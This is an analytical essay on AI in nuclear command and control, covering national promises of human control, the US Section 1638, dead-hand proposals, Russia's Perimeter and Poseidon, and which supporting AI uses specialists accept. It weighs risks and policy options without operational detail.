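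The United States may also have had a broader reason for opposing the nuclear resolution. On the same day, it voted against a resolution on military AI in general, which passed by 167 votes to 5, although it had supported a similar text in 2024. Klare quotes the American delegation as objecting that the general resolution could lead towards "a global governance regime" for AI. France and the United Kingdom did not oppose that resolution, so they seem to have objected to the nuclear text in particular, while the Trump administration was resisting UN involvement in AI more widely.

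Some supporters were unhappy too. Egypt's delegate regretted that the sponsors had given up much of the draft's ambition, only for the nuclear-armed states to "turn their back" on it. Switzerland abstained in a separate vote on a paragraph about AI's technical limits. It thought the paragraph confused general digital risks, such as intrusion, with weaknesses specific to AI, and might overstate the risk by implying that AI errors could directly cause nuclear incidents. The Swiss were right that the drafting is muddled, since the paragraph also treats automation bias, people's tendency to follow a machine against other evidence, as something that affects training data and algorithm design.

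### Positions and silences of the other five

Explaining India's abstention, its delegate said that "decisions to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans", that AI could improve NC3, and that states should not stigmatise a whole technology. He or she added that the subject needed more discussion because states lack a common understanding of some of the concepts. This official statement was a change from a month earlier, when Su and colleagues had described the Indian debate as unofficial, citing mainly academics and retired officers.

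India's promise is about as narrow as the one Biden and Xi made. In October 2025 its government also sent the First Committee a five-part framework for trustworthy military AI, which calls human judgement and oversight essential, according to ORF. ORF's analysts see little sign that India will automate its NC3 soon, because political leaders keep such tight control over the weapons. They also want India to upgrade its NC3, and they warn against rigid doctrine, so they would probably not welcome a more detailed promise.

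On paper Pakistan has promised more than India, because it endorsed the REAIM blueprint, which covers informing and executing nuclear decisions as well as making them. But endorsing a long summit document is a weaker signal than making a statement about one's own arsenal. According to RSIS, Pakistan objected that resolution 80/23 left out nuclear risks from AI outside NC3 and did not account for differences in how nuclear-armed states manage their systems and what they disclose. The first objection is understandable, because a promise about NC3 would not have covered the cruise missiles with which India struck an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres in May 2025. Su and colleagues report that those missiles used AI for guidance and target recognition. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear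 warhead.

Russia argued that the nuclear-armed states should discuss the matter among themselves before the General Assembly took it up. This objection concerns where to hold the discussion and doesn't show what Russia would agree to. Su and colleagues cite Western studies that find broad agreement among Russian experts on keeping humans central to nuclear use, which also seems to match the Russian military's near-term thinking. These outside readings of an expert debate are reassuring, but the Kremlin could change course without breaking any promise.

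Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so it can hardly promise human control over them. After the committee vote in 2025, its delegate explained Israel's positions on nuclear testing and material for bombs but did not mention the AI resolution.

By contrast, North Korea's parliament passed a law in September 2022 that provides for an "automatic" and immediate nuclear strike, under a plan decided in advance, if an enemy attack endangers the command system. The law also gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the nuclear forces. It does not mention AI, and "automatic" may only mean that officers would carry out standing orders. But North Korea has not ruled out using a machine, and it is the only nuclear-armed state to have published a law of this kind.

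### American law

In December 2024 Congress put a version of the American promise into law. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 makes it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include checks that an order is genuine and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires "positive human actions".

A new president cannot simply replace Section 1638, as they could the Nuclear Posture Review, but it is otherwise weaker. Congress wrote it as a statement of policy, using the word "should", which gives a court or an inspector little to enforce. Its requirement for human action covers carrying out the president's decision, but not the warning and advice behind it. The Pentagon could comply with that requirement even if an AI system wrote the president's threat briefing and nobody checked it.

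Some members of Congress have wanted a firmer rule. In April 2023 a bipartisan group introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have barred the government from spending money on nuclear launches by autonomous systems that lack meaningful human control. That Congress ended without passing it. The draft that a Senate committee approved in June 2026 contains a similar prohibition.

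A legal prohibition would be much harder to ignore than a statement of policy. But the draft's nuclear clause covers only the decision to launch, so it would make roughly what Biden and Xi affirmed legally binding and leave the "informing" part of the American promise to the Pentagon. The clause has this scope for a practical reason, which is that a lawyer can tell whether a machine made the decision but would struggle to tell whether it had too much influence on the person who did.

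### Where the promises stand in December 2026

It is uncertain how far the Trump administration considers itself bound by the 2022 wording. The Biden White House repeated that wording in October 2024 in a list of AI uses prohibited for national security agencies. Both documents are executive policy, which a later president can replace without approval from Congress.

The American position may have shifted by late 2025. The preamble to UN General Assembly resolution 80/23 attributes the "informing and executing" promise to France and the United Kingdom but not to the United States, which co-authored the 2022 paper that made it. American diplomats may not have wanted the resolution to quote their government, or the drafters may have had another reason. However, in his 2025 testimony General Cotton still described AI as an aid to human decisions. The American promise of 2022 is therefore best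 treated as uncertain, and section 1638 as the firmer commitment, though it covers less.

The administration may not have had to settle the question yet. Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that bringing AI into nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to uses such as planning and intelligence analysis. Work continues on some nuclear applications, including NC3 cybersecurity.

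The understanding between Washington and Beijing rests on one meeting. Biden left office nine weeks later, and the two leaders had signed no agreement that would bind a successor. In a June 2026 review of the previous two years, Scharre and Depp described progress among nuclear-armed states as modest and gave the 2024 statement as their example, calling it "a valuable first step". It was valuable mainly because China's leader personally accepted at least the core of the American, British and French wording, which China had not endorsed before.

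Support for wider declarations has weakened. Only about a third of the governments at the February 2026 REAIM summit in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed its closing declaration. The United States and China did not, although the United States had endorsed the 2024 blueprint, which included a sentence on nuclear weapons.

UN General Assembly resolution 80/23 put the subject on the agenda of the session that opened in September 2026. Mexico, its sponsor, seems willing to acknowledge the benefits that the nuclear powers wanted the text to mention. At a forum in New York on 29 November, the Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto accepted that AI might improve situational awareness and identify threats more accurately, but warned that its speed could leave less time for deliberation and for calming a crisis (Karim 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*). If Mexico put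 the benefits into a future resolution, France and the United Kingdom would have to support it or find another objection.

The 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons have also called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. They did so on 4 December 2026, at the end of their first review conference, which all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted. An Associated Press report in the Daily Sitka Sentinel, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), quotes their warning about AI in "nuclear command, control, communication and early warning systems". This wording explicitly includes early warning, whereas resolution 80/23 leaves its inclusion unclear because definitions of NC3 differ.

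## Uses widely regarded as unacceptable

Every government that has promised human control of nuclear weapons has thereby rejected a machine that orders a launch. Specialists reject three other uses almost as widely, because each would take the same decision away from people by a less direct route:

- A machine concludes that an attack is under way, and its finding triggers a launch with no further human decision.
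- AI creates, alters or authenticates a launch order.
- An uncrewed vehicle carrying a nuclear weapon chooses its own target or the moment of attack.

According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, nobody has seriously proposed giving a computer the decision to launch. Two American deterrence specialists, Lowther and McGiffin (2019), came close in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, which suggested a system that would detect an attack, pick a response that the president had approved beforehand, and order it. Although the president would have decided what to do in a given situation, software would determine whether that situation had arisen. In a crisis that is most of the decision, so the objections to a machine that orders a launch apply to this system too.

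### The argument against machine launch authority

The argument has five premises:

1. A mistaken launch would do irreversible harm.
2. Nobody can rule out an error by the machine.
3. Nobody can test the machine on a real nuclear attack.
4. Nobody could correct a mistake in time.
5. A person must be responsible for a decision to kill on this scale.

The harm from a nuclear launch would be irreversible however reliable AI became, but the same is true of a launch ordered by a president, so irreversibility alone is no reason to prefer human control. It matters because it makes launching on a false alarm a worse mistake than failing to retaliate. A launch on a false alarm would start a nuclear war. A failure to retaliate would come after the attack had happened, and would do damage mainly if the enemy had foreseen it and attacked for that reason.

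The premise about error would lapse, at least as critics usually state it, if AI made fewer mistakes than people. But the choice is not really between a machine and a person. It is between a machine acting alone and a machine whose warning a person must confirm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a very good system reports a false attack once in 10,000 years, and that a credulous leader would go along with nine false reports in ten. The chance of a mistaken launch is then

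1/10,000 × 9/10 = about 1 in 11,000 per year.

Even this leader makes a mistaken launch slightly less likely, and one who believed only one false report in ten would cut the risk to 1 in 100,000. Requiring a person's approval can raise the risk only if designers tolerate more false alarms because someone is there to catch them. But a dead or hesitant leader may fail to answer a real attack. The case for removing the person therefore depends on how much a state would lose if that happened, as well as on how good the software is.

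Because there are no real attacks to test on, a system might be safer than any president without anybody being able to show it. Officers could run the software for years alongside the present system, without connecting it to any missile, and count its mistakes. If it made none in *n* years, the highest yearly error rate *p* that still fits the record at 95 per cent confidence satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Sixty years without a mistake would show only that the rate was probably below 1 in 20 per year, and showing directly that the system met Saltini and Pan's threshold of one in ten million would take 30 million years.

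Engineers can test narrow parts of the system much faster, such as judging whether a heat signature is a missile, but recognising a launch is very different from recognising a nuclear attack. Lowther and McGiffin (2024) point out in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* that presidents don't take part in nuclear exercises, so the human decision-maker is also untested. This is a fair criticism of current practice, but American and Soviet officers have rejected several convincing false alarms, which provides a small but real record of human judgement.

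The chance to correct a mistake depends more on how quickly the system launches than on how reliable it is. An hour's delay before launch would leave time to cancel, if anyone with the authority to do so were still alive. A system meant to fire silo missiles before enemy warheads land could not wait long.

Of the premises for keeping nuclear launch decisions with humans, responsibility is the one that better AI affects least. *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) quotes a 1970s IBM training document which held that a computer must never make a management decision because nobody can hold it accountable. As an argument about blame, this is weaker than it looks, because a president who had delegated the decision by standing order could still be blamed, and few courts might remain after a nuclear war to hold anyone accountable.

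A better reason to keep the launch decision with humans is that a leader facing a real attack may decide not to retaliate, because the attack is small or looks accidental, or because killing millions of people in return would achieve nothing. Podvig (2025) writes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to answer a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion. A machine that launched in response to every attack would remove that choice, even if it detected every attack correctly.

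### The case for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin reason that an enemy holds back because it expects retaliation, which American leaders need time to order. In the 1950s, Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive, but a submarine-launched missile takes about 15 minutes. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might leave them six minutes. Stealthy cruise missiles are hard to track and could hit the command network before a larger attack.

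If retaliation depends on an order from the president, an enemy might hope to prevent it by killing the president or cutting the president's communications before the order goes out. In a bad enough crisis, that hope could make a first strike look worth the risk. If retaliation did not depend on the president's survival, killing the president would not prevent it.

In 2019 Lowther and McGiffin compared a dead hand with three alternatives, and thought all of them had serious drawbacks. The United States could build forces more likely to survive an attack, such as by putting land-based missiles on roads and railways, but it would have to absorb a first strike and might lose its leaders. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming, a policy they call "antithetical to American values". Or it could place missiles near its rivals' borders to frighten them into arms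 control, but this might start an arms race instead. They conceded that AI was no panacea and that there are no repeated trials of nuclear war to learn from. They cared more that the government did something than which option it chose.

Their 2024 version adds a procedure in which the president and advisers, soon after an election, would work through possible attacks and choose a response to each. In manual mode, software would speed up the warning and show the president the response chosen for the most similar attack. In automatic mode, the software would match the attack to one of the chosen responses and authorise it itself. A president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the enemy. At each step, several algorithms of different designs would have to agree, and any disagreement would bring in a human.

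A president who had spent days in peacetime thinking about nuclear attacks would probably decide better than one who first saw the options with minutes left. That benefit comes from the preparation, so a president could get all of it in manual mode.

O'Brien replies that the new weapons change less than they seem to. Russia's Avangard, a hypersonic glider launched on a ballistic missile, is slower over a long flight than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives leaders more time. Submarines could already fire cruise missiles at Washington during the Cold War. The danger is therefore old, but it could still be large, and O'Brien accepts that Washington may always have been vulnerable to such missiles.

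A more damaging problem is that faster software doesn't help against the weapons that worry Lowther and McGiffin most. If the radars don't detect a cruise missile, an AI system that relies on them will miss it too.

Lowther and McGiffin's proposal also conflates two aims: launching the silo missiles before an attack destroys them, and making sure that killing the president does not prevent retaliation. Only the first requires speed, because submarines can wait hours or days for an order. A system built only for the second could wait until nuclear weapons had exploded on American soil, and so avoid launching on a false warning. Lowther and McGiffin instead want software to act on its own assessment of an incoming attack.

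Automatic mode would also run when warning data is hardest to trust or interpret. O'Brien notes that rivals have strong reasons to feed false data to American sensors before a war and to destroy sensors once it begins. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, add that a state preparing to strike first may look much like one preparing to launch because it fears being struck. Requiring several algorithms to agree would catch a fault in one of them, but not a fault in their shared data. In November 1979, algorithms reading NORAD's display feed would all have reported a mass attack, while algorithms reading the satellites and radars directly would have reported none.

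*Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) reports Horowitz's reply that a country with secure second-strike forces can tolerate changes in warning time because it can always retaliate. Lowther and McGiffin answer that a second strike means a first strike has already landed. That is true, but a dead hand would not stop the incoming missiles either. It could save American lives only by deterring the attack, which is also the purpose of missile submarines.

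Lowther and McGiffin's argument about command is stronger. Submarines that never receive an order may never retaliate, however well they hide. O'Brien proposes mobile command posts, backup communications, and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air to stay up longer. Submarines could also carry a sealed letter of last resort, like those British prime ministers write to leave instructions in case an attack kills them. Like a dead hand, the letter is a standing order, but a captain who opens it can still listen for signs of what has happened. These measures are more familiar than a dead hand and would fix much of the weakness without letting software start a war.

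### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built the system that people usually have in mind when they talk about a dead hand. Colonel Valery Yarynich perfected it, and it went on combat duty in 1985, according to West Hawaii Today (2012), which describes it as "partially automatic". Its name was Perimeter. Strictly, Podvig explains, that was only a communication system of rockets that could carry a launch order directly to the silos if other links failed. Most writers use the name for the whole arrangement for retaliating after a strike on Moscow. Combining Podvig's account with that of Horowitz and colleagues, it would have worked roughly as follows:

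1. During a suspected attack, the top political and military leaders send a preliminary command. In peacetime the forces physically cannot carry out a launch order, and this command makes them able to. It also authorises a reserve command post to act if the leaders die.
2. Sensors for light, radiation, shock waves in the ground and air pressure detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. The reserve post finds that it has lost contact with the leaders and the General Staff. Horowitz and colleagues report a wait of between 15 minutes and an hour.
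4. Officers in a deep bunker launch the command rockets, which transmit launch orders to the silos as they fly overhead.

Former Soviet officials interviewed by a Pentagon contractor in the early 1990s disagreed about whether the last step needed the officers. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that several described an automatic trigger that the Soviet Union had deployed for use only in crises. General Andrian Danilevich, however, said that the military had explored such a trigger but stopped because it was too dangerous and unreliable. Viktor Surikov, who claimed to have designed the trigger with his staff, said that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev had rejected the design and that it "was never realized" (interview in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995).

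The best evidence is a 1985 paper by Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Communist Party department for military industry. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) quotes his complaint that officials had not paid adequate attention to a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system, which leaders would activate in a crisis "with a notification to the adversary". An official in his position is unlikely to have asked for a system that already existed. The date also fits Surikov's story, since Akhromeyev became chief of the General Staff in September 1984.

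Podvig concludes that Soviet forces never operated in an automatic mode and that someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation. That is probably right for the Soviet period, although outsiders don't know how much freedom the officers had. Field mentions three officers, and a magazine article excerpted in Gizmodo's *Russia’s Doomsday Machine Still Activated* suggests that the person on duty might have been a senior minister or a 25-year-old fresh from a military academy. Such officers would have been in the loop but cut off from everyone, knowing little more than that bombs had gone off and Moscow was silent.

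Perimeter's defenders say that it made a mistaken war less likely. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) explains that leaders who received an ambiguous warning could switch the system on and wait. They could stand it down if the warning was false, and the Soviet Union would still retaliate after their deaths if it was real. Yarynich told Thompson that the purpose was "to avoid a tragic mistake". The secrecy fits this explanation, since a system the Americans did not know about could reassure Soviet leaders but could not deter an attack.

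How much it reassured them is harder to establish. Podvig writes that Soviet forces were not under pressure to "use them or lose them", because planners expected enough missiles to survive for retaliation. But Surikov told the interviewer that well-informed leaders doubted their forces could survive an attack, and so leaned towards striking first. Yarynich's testimony is good evidence of what the designers intended, but it doesn't show what a frightened leader would have done.

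If Perimeter reduced the pressure to launch early, it did so by letting leaders wait for explosions, which are much harder to mistake than a distant launch. This did not require an automatic trigger. Lowther and McGiffin present their system as an advance on Perimeter because it could respond before anything exploded, but responding that early would remove the feature that arguably made Perimeter safer than launch on warning.

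Perimeter probably still exists. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, has said that Russia modernised it, according to a translated news report in *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*. Russia has not published how it works now or whether it includes any AI.

### AI that writes or checks launch orders

An AI system that could produce a valid launch order would in effect have launch authority, whatever the rules said about who decides. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a human chain of command passes on the leader's decision in every known arrangement. Software that could alter an order would be nearly as dangerous as software that could create one. For example, a president might approve a strike on one base, but the crews might receive orders to strike a hundred.

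Machines already carry orders, and hardly anyone objects. Horowitz and colleagues describe a network that the US Strategic Air Command brought into service in 1968. Once a person had started a message, the network could deliver it even if an attack destroyed the command centres. AI that finds a working route for a message does the same job, as long as it cannot change the contents. Using AI to repair a garbled message is riskier, because a model that guessed missing characters would be writing part of the order. It is safer to reject the message and ask for it again.

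A learned model's approval should never replace the code that authenticates an order. A device that compares a code with a stored one gives a yes or a no, while a model that judged whether an order seemed genuine, perhaps from the sender's voice or the state of the world, would give only an estimate. Horowitz and colleagues warn that attackers can craft false data that neural networks misidentify with high confidence, and an enemy or rogue insider would have a strong motive to do so. The model could still be used to raise doubts about an order, which a person could then check.

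### Uncrewed weapons and Poseidon

Weapons designed to select their own target or moment of launch are widely regarded as unacceptable. Few people would say that a ballistic missile decides anything, even though nobody steers it to its target, because people choose the target and when to launch.

Horowitz and colleagues are especially concerned about uncrewed craft that could patrol with nuclear weapons, such as long-endurance drones. Someone might hack one, or its operators might lose control of it, and there would be no crew aboard to notice the problem. They suggest that such craft may still appeal to a state that fears losing its other forces in a first strike. A government that fears a coup might also want them, because it would need to trust fewer people.

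Even simple automation can affect where a weapon goes. After the Cold War, Russia and the United States stopped aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime. Horowitz and colleagues write that American missiles reportedly had targets in the middle of the ocean, while Russian missiles launched without a flight plan would reportedly revert to their wartime targets in the United States. If the report about Russian missiles is right, an accidental Russian launch might hit a city.

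Russia's Poseidon is the closest thing to an autonomous nuclear weapon now in development. It is a nuclear-powered torpedo about 20 metres long that can reportedly travel at 60 to 70 knots and dive as deep as a kilometre. President Vladimir Putin said that a submarine launched one on 28 October 2025 and that the torpedo's reactor ran for a time, according to The War Zone's *Russia’s New Nuclear Torpedo-Carrying Submarine Has Been Launched* (2025). The *Khabarovsk*, a submarine built to carry six Poseidons, first went to sea in August 2026, according to Russian military bloggers cited in The Insider's *Russian submarine capable of carrying Poseidon “nuclear super torpedo” goes to sea* (2026).

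Much less is public about how it would behave after launch. Army Recognition's *Russia may begin first sea trials of Khabarovsk nuclear submarine in 2026* describes it as operating independently, and Asia Times cites a 2021 report from the think tank Chatham House that calls it autonomous. Both descriptions would also fit a torpedo that follows a set course to a port the crew chose in advance and, like a ballistic missile, does not choose its own target.

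Russian officials present Poseidon as a weapon against aircraft carrier groups as well as coastal fortifications and infrastructure, according to the same Chatham House report. Unlike a port, a carrier group can move hundreds of miles in a day. To hit one after a long journey, Poseidon would need either updated instructions or the ability to find and identify the ships itself. If it found and identified them itself, it would clearly be choosing a target for a nuclear warhead. No public evidence shows that it has this ability.

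The long journey is a problem even for a fixed target. At 60 to 70 knots, a 4,000-nautical-mile crossing would take 57 to 67 hours, long enough for a war to end. Seawater blocks nearly all radio signals, so a torpedo at its reported depth could not receive an order to stop unless it came up towards the surface, and Russia has not said whether it would. A person would have chosen the target and the moment of launch, but might be unable to stop the torpedo if a ceasefire were agreed two days later.

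## Uses widely regarded as acceptable

Specialists mostly accept AI that maintains NC3 equipment, trains the people who run it, or checks whether states are keeping their disarmament commitments. Someone can usually correct the software's mistakes in these jobs before they affect a decision about nuclear weapons.

| Use | What the software does | Likely errors | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
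| Maintenance | Predicts which part will fail next | Flags a sound part, or misses a failing one | Technicians who inspect the part; for a miss, perhaps nobody until it breaks |
| Logistics | Schedules spare parts and repair crews | Sends a part late or to the wrong base | The people waiting for it |
| Network defence | Spots unusual traffic and blocks it | Blocks a genuine user, or lets an intruder in | The blocked user; for an intruder, perhaps nobody |
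| Message routing | Finds a path around damaged or jammed links | Picks a slow or compromised path | The recipient, but only if they are expecting a message |
| Sensor checks | Looks for signs that a sensor is faulty | Condemns a working sensor, or trusts a faulty one | Engineers who test it, or officers who compare it with other sensors |
| Training | Plays the enemy in an exercise | Behaves as no real enemy would | Instructors, if they know better |
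| Disarmament checks | Searches satellite images and trade records for banned activity | Flags innocent activity, or misses a violation | Analysts and the accused state; for a miss, perhaps nobody |

People notice false alarms quickly because they create work or get in the way. Misses are much harder to notice, so most of these tools are safer when they add to existing checks than when they replace them. A miss does little harm when technicians inspect parts on a fixed schedule as well as whenever the model flags one, because the next scheduled inspection can find the fault. If the air force drops the schedule to save money, a miss could leave a broken part in a silo.

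### From missile parts to trade records

The need is easiest to see in maintenance. The Minuteman III, America's only land-based nuclear missile, has been on alert for 55 years. General Stephen Davis runs Air Force Global Strike Command, which operates the missiles. He told the Senate in *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces* (Davis, 2026) that 98 per cent of them were fit for their mission, but that 410 risks from ageing could affect their availability. Replacement parts are hard to get and slow to arrive, so a few months' warning of a failure would be valuable.

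Companies have used AI to defend computer networks since at least 2005, in tools such as spam filters and antivirus programs (Hruby and Miller, 2021, *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*). Hruby and Miller think a modernised, digital NC3 system may need AI defences too. But intruders could tamper with the data used to train a model so that the model treats their traffic as normal, and its owners might not find out.

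Hruby and Miller imagine routing software that monitors the whole network, finds the best path for each message, and sets up new paths as needed. They argue this could make escalation less likely. American and Russian doctrine both allow a nuclear response to an attack on critical infrastructure, and a state whose communications recover quickly has less reason to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

In June 1980, NORAD sent out false missile counts that it could not see itself. A simple program that compared outgoing messages with the sensor data would have caught the fault. Machine learning is more useful for faults that nobody has thought to write a rule for, such as a sensor that slowly drifts out of calibration.

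AI's tendency to make things up might be useful in training. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, suggests that it could confront players with unexpected situations. This suits an exercise meant to stretch the imagination but is riskier in one meant to teach officers how Russia would respond, because they might remember the invented behaviour in a real crisis. Exercise software also has to stay off the live network. In November 1979, exercise data entered NORAD's live warning system and produced a false alert of a Soviet missile attack.

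Analysts check disarmament commitments mostly outside NC3, and they usually have weeks or months to do it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and a research partner tested AI on public trade data in 2019 and 2020. Hruby and Miller report that it could identify previously unknown companies that may have been involved in nuclear smuggling. They also quote a RAND working group's idea that a future AI system might judge treaty violations "without human input". That would be much harder to accept, because a state accused of cheating will want to see the evidence and dispute it with a person.

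AI could also help decide who is fit for nuclear duties. The Pentagon continuously evaluates people with these duties for signs of unreliability, such as debts, crimes or heavy drinking. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* suggests that software could sift this information and flag concerns for a person to review.

### What officials say they use or plan

It is unclear how many of these tools exist inside NC3. Mishra and Reiner wrote in September 2025 that narrow AI tools already help with monitoring, predictive maintenance and operator training. Three months earlier, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* had reported that nobody outside government knows how any given state uses AI for specific NC3 tasks.

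Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a February 2025 workshop of 30 specialists and officials. The participants agreed that AI was already in parts of the American system, but they seem to have meant mainly older, rule-based software. Much of the system was too old to run anything newer.

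American officers have mostly talked about what they would like AI to do. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports on a panel of Air Force and Space Force officers at a symposium that year. Major General Ty Neuman, who directs strategic plans at Global Strike Command, wanted AI to find the "fastest and most secure pathway" for a message from the president to the forces. He said a human operator would not be able to tell which of many signals an enemy had compromised. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using past data to plan maintenance and upgrades, and to follow trends in cybersecurity.

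Neuman also insisted on a human in the loop, because AI is only as good as its data, which an enemy might corrupt. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the claim that operators could not judge the routes. Operators could still check that nobody had altered the message, which matters more than its route.

Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, who oversees nuclear matters on the Air Force staff, told an audience not to worry because the president would always make the decision to use nuclear weapons. That is reassuring about machine launches. With the support uses, the president would still make the decision, but the concern is that they might affect what the president knows or whom the president can reach.

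In June 2026, Scharre and Depp judged that nuclear AI was a low priority at the Pentagon. The only nuclear use they named as still making progress was NC3 cybersecurity. Hays adds that the United States has not explicitly decided to put AI into the parts of NC3 where people make critical decisions.

### What makes a use acceptable

The accepted uses generally have four features in common:

- People can recover from an error.
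- Someone can check the output against the facts, as when a technician opens up a part.
- There is time to do so.
- The output does not feed an assessment of whether an attack is under way.

Most of these features appear in some form in the literature. Speakers at the 2025 workshop were less worried about outputs that people could check without time pressure. Saltini favours narrow tasks with backups and human oversight. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* lists six conditions that lower the risk: the stakes are low, there is time for review, there is a clear way to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, the worst consequences can be limited, businesses already do something similar, and the rest of the system can work without the AI. Predictive maintenance does well on all six.

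According to the article, a use makes more sense the more of these conditions it meets. That is a reasonable first screen, but a tool could meet five of the six and still be unacceptable if its errors might convince a president that an attack had begun. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* handles this better by calling for stricter oversight wherever a failure could directly affect escalation or the credibility of deterrence.

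The four features also depend on circumstances. A technician who has a week to check a part in peacetime may have an hour in a crisis. An output that normally goes only to a repair shop may end up in a general's briefing.

### How the early ranking changed

In one of the first systematic comparisons, Hruby and Miller charted five uses by benefit and risk, based on their own judgement rather than measurements. They rated reliable communication, which included network defence and routing, as the most beneficial and least risky use in NC3, and automated retaliation as the riskiest. Early warning and decision support fell in between, although the paper's summary called decision support relatively low risk. Even for communications, they advised trying AI in less dangerous military systems first.

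Later authors have split these broad categories into smaller tasks. Hays rates maintenance, training and the monitoring of communication links as low risk, but automatic rerouting as medium risk. New routes might accidentally leave out key decision-makers, and some authority would then in practice pass to whoever was still connected. Separating monitoring from rerouting improves on the 2021 ranking, because software that reports a broken link has much less power than software that changes who receives a message.

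Views on decision support have also become more cautious. Participants in the 2025 workshop put it among the higher-risk uses, along with planning and targeting. Confidence in human oversight has weakened too. NTI (2025), which published Hruby and Miller's paper, reports concern among its advisers that a human in the loop may be necessary but not sufficient.

### Two ways a support tool could affect a launch decision

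Suppose that during a crisis, network-defence software detects strange traffic on the line between a radar and the warning centre, and cuts the line to stop an intruder from spreading. In an office, this would be sensible and would at worst inconvenience an employee.

If a satellite falsely reported missiles a few minutes later, with the line still down, officers would lack some of the independent radar evidence that helped them dismiss the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. They might also wonder whether an enemy had cut the line as the opening move of an attack. An enemy who understood the software could even deliberately make the software cut the line.

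Engineers can decide in advance, line by line, what the defence software may cut by itself. It could isolate an office network, for example, but never cut the last working link to a radar or to the president's advisers. This compromise is better than having a person approve every cut to a critical line, because a real intruder could do a lot of damage while that person was deciding. Whenever the software did cut a line, the warning centre's screens should show that it was responsible, so that nobody mistook the silence for enemy action.

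A maintenance model could cause trouble more slowly. The United States deploys about 400 Minuteman IIIs, of which roughly 392 would be ready at Davis's 98 per cent rate. If, after a software update, the model wrongly reported that 100 of the working missiles had a failing part, technicians in peacetime would inspect a few, find nothing wrong and distrust the rest of the list. In a crisis there might not be time to check, and commanders would believe they had only 292 working missiles. A president who believed this might feel more pressure to launch the remaining missiles before an attack destroyed them.

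This could happen if maintenance records fed automatically into reports on the state of the forces. According to TWZ, General Cotton said in November 2024 that AI could save a lot of time in understanding "the status of my forces".

The same error could also affect war plans. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, describes how reliability figures for weapons enter the calculation of "damage expectancy", the chance that an attack destroys its target. (Hayes and Hays are different analysts.) Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warhead works 90 per cent of the time and, if it works, destroys its target 90 per cent of the time. One warhead then has a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent chance of success. If a faulty model persuades planners that the warhead works only 60 per cent of the time, the chance falls to 54 per cent. They would need two warheads to get back to about the same level:

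1 − (1 − 0.54)² = 79 per cent.

A mistake about spare parts would have doubled the number of warheads aimed at the target. In practice, the reliability figures come from operational tests, so this would happen only if planners let the model's predictions influence those figures. Under a better rule, the model could order an inspection, but only a technician's finding could change a missile's official status or reliability figure. This would prevent most of the harm in both cases.

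### Should AI stay out of NC3 altogether?

Some people would keep AI out of even these supporting roles. At the 2025 workshop, participants with government experience said that people who work on NC3 are unwilling to take risks with it. They thought most would therefore agree that adding AI would do more harm than good, both because AI makes mistakes and because of how it would look. Others worried that AI would spread as people used its results for purposes nobody had intended. As in the missile example, this might happen without anyone deciding to give AI a larger role. Staff who rely on the software may also lose the skills they would need if it failed.

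A common reply is that leaving the existing systems as they are would also be risky, because they fail too. In 1980, a single faulty chip sent bomber crews running to their aircraft. Davis describes today's NC3 as built on Cold War-era architecture, with no margin left in the older forces.

But AI is only one way to fix the old equipment. New parts, more technicians or a simple error check might achieve as much with less risk. The Federation of American Scientists found no agreed American method for comparing AI with such alternatives, and recommends making the comparison before adopting any AI tool.

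A complete ban would also be hard to define. Staff who write reports about nuclear weapons almost certainly use word processors that suggest the next word, as *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* points out, and nobody objects to that. A ban would not cover neighbouring military systems, which Saltini warns can affect escalation without being part of NC3. Banning AI from maintenance would give up a benefit to avoid a danger that a technician's inspection can mostly remove. A ban is easier to justify for software that can cut or reroute critical links by itself, because people may not discover its mistakes until they need the link.

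## The disputed case of early warning

Early-warning systems are used to judge whether an attack is under way, so AI in this role cannot be separated from launch decisions, unlike software that orders spare parts. Many specialists still want AI there because better warning could mean fewer false alarms. At the 2025 workshop, the Federation of American Scientists heard early warning described as a low-stakes use, but that description referred to rule-based software. Shanahan lists better warning among AI's possible stabilising effects, but expects the risks of speeding up nuclear decisions to outweigh AI's benefits.

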